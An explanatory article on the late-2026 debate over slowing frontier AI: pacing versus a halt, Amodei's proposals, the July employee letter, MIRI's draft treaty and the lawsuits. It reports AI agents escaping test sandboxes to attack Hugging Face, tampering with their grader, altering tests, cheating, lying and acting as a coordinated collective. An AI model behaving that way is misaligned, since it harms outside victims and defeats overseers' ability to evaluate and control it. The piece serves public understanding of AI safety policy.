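# Can AI development be slowed down? Agent behaviour, self-improvement, independent evaluation and kill switches

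## What slowing AI means and how the debate began

Slowing AI development means deliberately making the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, improve more slowly. A few companies build these models, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. Several Chinese companies are some months behind. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI, and a group of AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) had attacked an outside company without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

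Their agreement to slow down is less clear than it sounds, because building a model involves a series of different activities, and a company can slow one while continuing the others at full speed.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a piece of text to work out what should come next. A company produces the weights in stages rather than writing them by hand.

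Research comes first and continues throughout development. Staff test changes to the model's design, data and training procedure on small models, where a failed idea wastes little money, and then apply the ideas that work to a large one.

The next stage is the large training run, or pretraining. The model receives an enormous body of text and code, split into short fragments called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on many thousands of chips, for weeks or months. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage and gives a model its basic abilities.

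After that, the company trains the model further by trial and reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader (often another piece of software) scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely. This training does much to turn a predictor of text into an agent that can work for hours. But the model may also learn to alter the tests, which is easier than repairing the program. A model is called misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

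The next stage is testing, which in practice starts during training. Evaluators check what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, and how it behaves when it has the chance to cheat. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep the model away from real systems.

Staff also use the model inside the company, sometimes long before its public release. It writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, and some of that work goes into the next model. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. The loop is "full" once it no longer needs people.

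Release is the last stage. A company can give customers access to the model but keep the weights private, so it can still withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough computers can run a copy, and nobody can withdraw the model.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Progress through these stages depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. A common rule of thumb is that a pretraining run takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens. A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on twenty trillion tokens would need roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Algorithms include the model's design, the training procedure and the methods for keeping thousands of chips busy at once. With better algorithms, a model can reach the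 same ability using less compute. Data is the text, code and images the model learns from, along with tasks whose answers can be scored, which are used for training by trial and reward.

Compute, algorithms and data differ in how easily anyone could limit them. Chips are physical and expensive, and an inspector can count them, but an employee can take a better algorithm to a rival just by remembering it. If a government froze the compute used in every training run, models would still improve as algorithms and data did, only more slowly.

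### Slowing one stage and not another

During 2026 companies slowed down, or announced that they would, at nearly every stage on this list.

Anthropic delayed the release of a model called Mythos from February to June and, by Amodei's own later account, lost much of a lead of several months as a result. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is scathing about the company's later announcements, describes the episode. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both slowed testing by pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI also stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks, and The Indian Express reported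 in September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

In November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued, and dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to security, monitoring and similar jobs, UA.News reported. The company also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Customers would have noticed little of this, since Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the delay.

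A company can hold back a release while research continues, or hold back a training run while releases continue. Holding back a release keeps a model away from people who would misuse it, but does not limit what the model might do inside the company. The agents behind the July attack, for example, were still being tested. Holding back a training run postpones the next model but leaves every existing one in service.

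A one-time delay of six weeks postpones a single model, but a wait before every new model slows the rate of progress. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a frontier model helps build its successor. If a company produced a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait each time would extend the interval to nine months if all other work stopped during the wait. Research by other means would probably continue, so the interval would be shorter than that.

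### Pacing, a halt and a kill switch

Three terms recur in the debate, and people often run them together.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The word became popular in July 2026 through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributed much of the letter's success to this approach, because people who disagreed about whether the moment had come could still sign, and the new word let them avoid older ones like "pause" and "shutdown". Amodei adopted the word in September and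 wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version with checkpoints, in which a model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could go further.

A halt is a stop to the development of more capable frontier models, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. People use the word "pause" for both halting and pacing. Headlines called Anthropic's six-week delay a pause, yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced it, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay was consistent with that view because it was a form of pacing, in which one company postponed one training run and continued smaller research. A halt would cover everything that makes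 frontier models more capable, and most people who want one want it to cover every company.

A kill switch is any mechanism for stopping an AI system quickly, from ending one process to shutting down data centres. It acts on a system that is already running, whereas pacing and a halt act on systems that do not exist yet. Even a perfect worldwide halt would not stop an existing agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, and the owner of a system with a perfect kill switch could still start training a stronger model the day after using it. Someone can therefore coherently want either measure without the other, although they overlap in extreme cases, because cutting the power to a data centre also ends any training there.

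### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

The July letter was one event in a sequence that had begun three years earlier.

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and no such pause followed.
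- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the open internet and hacked another company, as Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported; the victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within the decade.
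- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, put it, formalised industry self-regulation.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published the second essay, with an outline for legislation and the news of the delayed training run.

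More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei and Altman did not. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. This was a fair point, since AI development has many stages, but the letter did specify training, and its organisers suggested using the compute in a training run to measure how powerful a system was. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of existing AI, thought the letter was sensationalist and distracted from problems people already had. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was far too weak and wanted a pause with no end date. A year later, the Institute observed that instead of pausing, companies had invested vast sums in the infrastructure for training bigger models. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

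Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little use for the extra months. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, today's models do have the faults that researchers need to study. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, the attempt to make models behave as people intend, but it is a weaker answer to the letter as a whole. The signatories also wanted time for regulation, for independent audits before training and for tracking large pools of compute, none of which had to wait for stronger models.

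Coxon's resignation posts reached a far larger public, more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that builds its own successors. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they express more fear in private than in the press. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it is hard to read his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

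Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though The Indian Express attributed that figure to Coxon. The writer Cal Newport, who quotes the reply, was appalled by it, but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he also recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Fortune (2026) credited Coxon with giving up the shares but criticised the post for what it left unsaid, and noted that its main appeal was to other AI researchers. The exchange is good evidence of what some well-placed people believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. It also did not settle what people who share the belief should do, since Coxon left and Hubinger was still at Anthropic.

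### Where the positions divide

Much of the dispute is about facts. People disagree about whether the July attack showed behaviour that more capable agents will repeat with worse consequences, or mainly that a test was badly secured. They also disagree about how much AI is already speeding up its own development, since faster self-improvement leaves less time to act. A third disagreement is about how much useful safety work could be done in a delay of six weeks or a year, and whether that work would justify postponing medical and economic benefits.

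Competition divides them more sharply. Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026) reported that, on the day of the accord, President Trump argued that because of China the United States could not let fear of the risks slow it down, and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins outright. The employees who signed the July letter also said that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, but they concluded that governments should build the means to slow everybody together. Much of the argument is therefore about whether rivals would join a slowdown and stay in it.

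Checking whether a company has slowed down is also difficult. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the run begin. The White House accord provides for external auditors but sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). If slowing fails or comes too late, the question remains whether anyone could switch off an advanced system that was doing harm, and who would have the authority to order it.

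## The case for slowing without stopping

Many advocates of pacing are employed by the companies that would have to slow down. They disagree about how urgent the matter is and what governments should do, but they share a fairly modest position, which the July letter set out.

### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, makes a conditional argument and does not claim that AI is already out of control. According to the paper, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments and companies might want to buy time at that point, but nobody yet has the means to do it. The paper therefore asks for tools, but does not name any or say when anyone should use them.

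The number of names rose from 1,134 on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). That is a small share of the companies' staff, so the total is weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks. The seniority of the signatories is more informative, since they include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, five of Anthropic's co-founders, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also put out statements of support, while Meta declined to comment, as Gold reported.

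The signatories did not agree on much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. A government can infer from these comments that many senior researchers want a brake to exist, but not when they would use it.

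### Amodei's argument

Amodei signed the letter and then went further. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. His complaint then was that politics moved too slowly for AI. By September he wanted AI to slow down as well. The argument of the September essay can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

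1. AI now does enough of the work of building AI that capabilities have grown drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
2. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a devoted collective and sacrificed themselves for the group. A swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage, and such a swarm might exist within 6 to 12 months.
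3. Today's models, unlike those of 2023, have the faults that alignment researchers need to study, so extra time now would produce knowledge.
4. If researchers had another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei concludes that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He worries that a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

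Danger alone would not justify slowing down; the case also depends on what people would do with the extra time. If researchers had nothing to learn in that time, a slowdown would only postpone the same accident, which was Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he proposes for the time: more careful day-to-day operations, work on alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He adds that the public needs time to decide how it wants to use the technology.

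Amodei's numbers also imply a larger slowdown than the word "pacing" suggests. Suppose the critical level is 12 months away at the current rate. To gain one extra year, companies would have to halve their rate of progress, and to gain two they would have to cut it to a third. If the critical level is only 6 months away, the rate would have to fall to a third or a fifth. Amodei presents the 6 to 12 months as a worry, not a forecast, and he doesn't say that the botnet marks the critical level, so the slowdown he needs could be gentler. But if his worry is right, delaying each model by a few weeks would gain far less than a year or two.

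### From three steps to five principles

The September essay proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such agreements between rivals may break antitrust law, so the companies would need the government's permission. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of ambition for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

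In November he turned to compulsion. One careless company could endanger everybody, he argued, so the law should bind frontier developers as it binds aircraft and drug makers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) both set out his five principles in detail:

1. Risk assessment: a company would assess each new frontier model when it begins training the model and when staff begin using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
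2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: this is the 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor.
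5. Pacing the frontier: regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. He does not specify the thresholds and would leave that to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with the rules.

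Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gave much of its space to people who want a ban, but acknowledged that the plan had more detail and more explicit limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked most of the principles but doubted that the first two would be effective. He could not see how to specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game. His doubt seems right about the reports but not about the power to block a training run, which would be the strongest measure on the list if Congress really granted it.

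### Why he rejects a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states applies to pacing as well as to a pause. If American companies do either and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks, though it shrinks faster under a pause. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can protect the lead. This reply supports a slowdown too small to use up the lead, but it is not an argument against a pause that China joined. Such a pause is at the top of his own list of possible agreements with China.

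The benefits are more personal for him. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If so, more people will die for every year of delay, including delay from pacing. He accepts some of that harm because he thinks a serious accident would do more.

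Amodei's case depends most on his remaining belief, that AI can be built safely. Readers who share it will see a full stop as a waste, but others will think that pacing only delays disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. That is a fair question, because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to stopping at all or only to stopping while others continue.

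### What the other company heads endorsed

Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared what Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk each said in September about slowing down, and concluded that no two had proposed the same thing.

Altman came closest to Amodei's position, agreeing on the need to pace the frontier and promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. His reasons were somewhat different. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after the July attack, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Altman told a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" around the new capabilities. Hardening includes work such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers can exploit it, which takes time but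 doesn't require understanding a model's motives.

Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He pointed to his own plan, published on 14 July, for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would give the body their frontier models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for cyber and biological dangers, weak safeguards and signs of deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Hassabis did not offer to open DeepMind to embedded evaluators. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the plan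 did not specify what to do once a model proved dangerous. According to Infobae, the plan does allow the body to coordinate a slowdown if that seems necessary, but does not specify what would make it necessary.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" and named no measure. A few days earlier he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as staged.

Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has the least clear position. The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) reported that in a post on 13 September he welcomed embedded evaluators and the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal", but wanted to accelerate the spread of AI's benefits and warned against control by "a handful of entities". Two days later an interviewer asked him whether frontier development needed to slow down. According to 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, he answered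 that the main thing was to get the technology into wide use. He said that an agent that hacks its way to a goal has a bug, and that engineers should stop it and fix it, as they would a database that loses data. This argument supports halting a faulty product but gives no reason to slow one that works, and it assumes that engineers can find the fault.

In September, the leaders agreed on outside scrutiny and a general direction. None of the four Infobae compared had given a rate or a date for slowing down. Hassabis's standards body arguably had the widest backing of any specific proposal. Altman, Musk and Nadella had endorsed it in July.

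### Preparing the option first

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that generally wants technology to advance faster, examined the July letter and made a more cautious version of the case. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace self-improvement is a good response. They judge that the evidence supports rapid progress towards automation, but that nobody knows how much automation would accelerate AI progress, and that the other two claims rest mostly on qualitative argument.

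They propose making pacing conditional. The government would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute out of that research and into safety work, defences for society, or getting existing AI into wider use. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The Institute does not think the present level of automation justifies any of this. Like Amodei, it leaves CAISI to set the thresholds.

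In the meantime, it proposes measures that would be worth having even if the fear proves wrong. They should target only serious and irreversible harms, leave the spread of existing AI alone, avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries, and not create a regulator that is easy to misuse. The 23 recommendations include incident reporting, research on verification, better biosecurity and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. If Amodei's botnet would cause $200 billion in damage, for example, that budget would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an event by about 1 in 2,400. A competent testing agency would also be useful for other things.

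Some items are more expensive. Tighter chip controls, for instance, reduce American and allied firms' sales whether or not AI ever automates its own research. The Institute has another argument that doesn't depend on the size of the risk, and it resembles Sawyer's reason for signing. If something goes badly wrong and no plan exists, politicians will act anyway, probably with a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centres. So even people who think the danger is overblown have reason to want a plan ready.

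### Whether anyone can measure the pace

Several people sympathetic to pacing admit that they don't know how to define it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still thought "pacing" a better word than "pause". Zvi noted in December, in *Being Against Handoverism*, that Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap on the rate of progress. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes.

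This is a serious problem for a literal speed limit, but less so for most of what Amodei and the Institute now propose, because a rule can slow development without measuring its speed. Drug regulators, for example, withhold approval until a company has done the trials, without calculating how fast pharmacology is advancing. Similarly, an inspector with access can count the days in a waiting period, and a capability threshold requires a test result at one moment, not a growth rate.

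But nobody has yet chosen the test or the score. A cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve. A limit on capability would be closer to what people fear, but capability is much harder to measure reliably than compute. The agents in the July attack tried to break into the program that was grading them, and a threshold would depend on that kind of program. A company close to the threshold would also have a reason to want a low score. Until an agency publishes thresholds and tests that hold up under those conditions, "pacing" describes a type of rule but sets no specific limit.

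### Raising money while asking to slow down

The companies that back pacing have also been raising money to go faster. When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing a share listing that The New Indian Express expected to exceed two trillion dollars. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and models, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay as marketing for the listing. Anthropic went public in November, and the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay to his next model. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing new models, which they defended as consistent with pacing.

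The fundraising doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. A company head who wants everybody to slow down would still raise money and keep building if rivals carried on, because slowing alone would lose the lead and change little else. A company head who only wants to sound responsible would do the same. We can tell them apart only by what they give up voluntarily. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off its share listing until 2027 and that Altman said the focus this year was on safety and responsible development. Anthropic has also given something up by delaying training, although little so far.

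The objection is stronger when it concerns the future. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work without losing commercial advantage. That would suit whichever company is ahead, and critics call it regulatory capture. Raising money now also makes it harder for a company to accept a slowdown later. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, but they still paid for growth, and a threshold that held back the next model would reduce that growth.

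## The case for a halt

Pacing assumes that researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe in the extra time a slowdown provides. People who want a halt think nobody has good grounds for that assumption. The US senator Bernie Sanders said in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ...".

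### Why extra months may not be enough

The most detailed version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty and the reasoning behind it.

Advocates of a halt start from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe. Nobody can read a model's weights well enough to predict how it will act in situations unlike its training. Even much easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

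A failure might also be permanent. Engineers learn from a plane crash because other planes and engineers remain, but people would not get a second attempt after building a system able to overpower them. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at that level of capability. Even training such a model and locking it away would be difficult to undo. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, that the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte and that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

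Nobody knows how much safety work is needed, so nobody can say whether one extra year, or five, would be enough. It is also unclear at what capability the danger begins, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. MIRI concludes that development beyond a cautious limit should stop until researchers can show that going further is safe, which may take decades.

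### Where this parts from pacing

Amodei shares much of this fear. He disagrees with MIRI mainly about how much work remains, because he expects another year or two of work to make a large difference.

The benefit of two extra years depends on how long the necessary work might take. If it is equally likely to take any length of time up to four years, the extra time would raise the chance of finishing in time by as much as 50 percentage points. With a range of up to forty years, the increase would be at most 5 points.

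Scher and colleagues are unsure whether the work will take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a long one because underestimating the problem could kill everybody. They concede that a short pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself and companies were far more careful than they are today. But a weak system may be unable to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust.

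MIRI's case for urgency doesn't require certainty of doom. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common among experts, but it doesn't show that a halt is better than pacing, which depends on how much of the risk each would remove.

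Pacing would become a halt in practice if safety research stalled and regulators strictly applied Amodei's capability thresholds. The two policies would still differ when the evidence is unclear, because most versions of pacing let a company continue, while a halt requires it to wait.

### Who is asking for what

The organisations that want a halt disagree about what should stop and what should end it.

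PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a pause on training the most powerful general models. It proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would allow such training only if developers could guarantee safety. ControlAI, a London campaign group that lobbies legislators, wants to prohibit superintelligence and in 2024 proposed a 20-year ban.

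The Future of Life Institute's much shorter statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement leaves open what developers should do about models below superintelligence. This helped it attract a wide range of signatories but makes it hard to enforce, because a company could keep improving its models and insist that the next one was not superintelligent.

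Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to close that gap in September 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for violations. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some existing models arguably do. Their press release uses the narrower test of exceeding people in most domains, and a court would need to know which definition they meant.

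Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won control of Congress. President Trump, who has resisted calls for oversight much lighter than a ban, could still veto the bill.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

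On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court, seeking a halt that would not need Congress. They want an immediate injunction forbidding each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its own best current model, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Hayes, in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*, lists a ban on recursive self-improvement among the requests. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that existing chatbots would stay in service.

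The groups' central claim is that the companies knowingly build systems they cannot control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack, which OpenAI did not discover until days later, and other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies themselves, including Anthropic, which had told investors that same week that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

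The groups are suing under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policy on safe AI development and on unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously. A private plaintiff can use section 17200 only if it has lost money or property, so the groups' ability to sue may depend on their claim, reported in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they diverted resources from other work.

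The incidents are probably easier to prove than the danger from models that do not yet exist. A court can examine a break-in that has happened, but the future danger is a forecast, and an executive's estimate of it is evidence of what the executive believes. A judge could accept everything about the incidents and still order better containment instead of a freeze.

Several states have asked for something closer to a halt. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. California's attorney general also brought a public nuisance case against OpenAI on 16 November, seeking to make it change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After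 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The nonprofits' case is at an early stage, and no hearing or ruling had been reported by early December. Even a complete victory would bind only five American companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. By MIRI's own reasoning, then, the injunction would achieve little unless it led to an international agreement.

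### What a halt would allow and forbid

MIRI's draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |

The upper limit on training computation is low. Training a model with a trillion weights on twenty trillion tokens would take about 120 times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the limit. Nobody could train an equivalent model under the limit, but people could keep using the original.

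The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue to improve.

Scher and colleagues would also stop research aimed at more capable general AI. They admit that stopping research is normally a bad idea, but include it because better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on compute. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the historical rate Scher and colleagues cite, a permitted training run would match the trillion-weight model in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold reduction each year, which would shorten that to about 14 months.

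The restrictions would end when certain conditions were met, not on a set date. Scher and colleagues suggest an alignment field with years of success, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to continue development.

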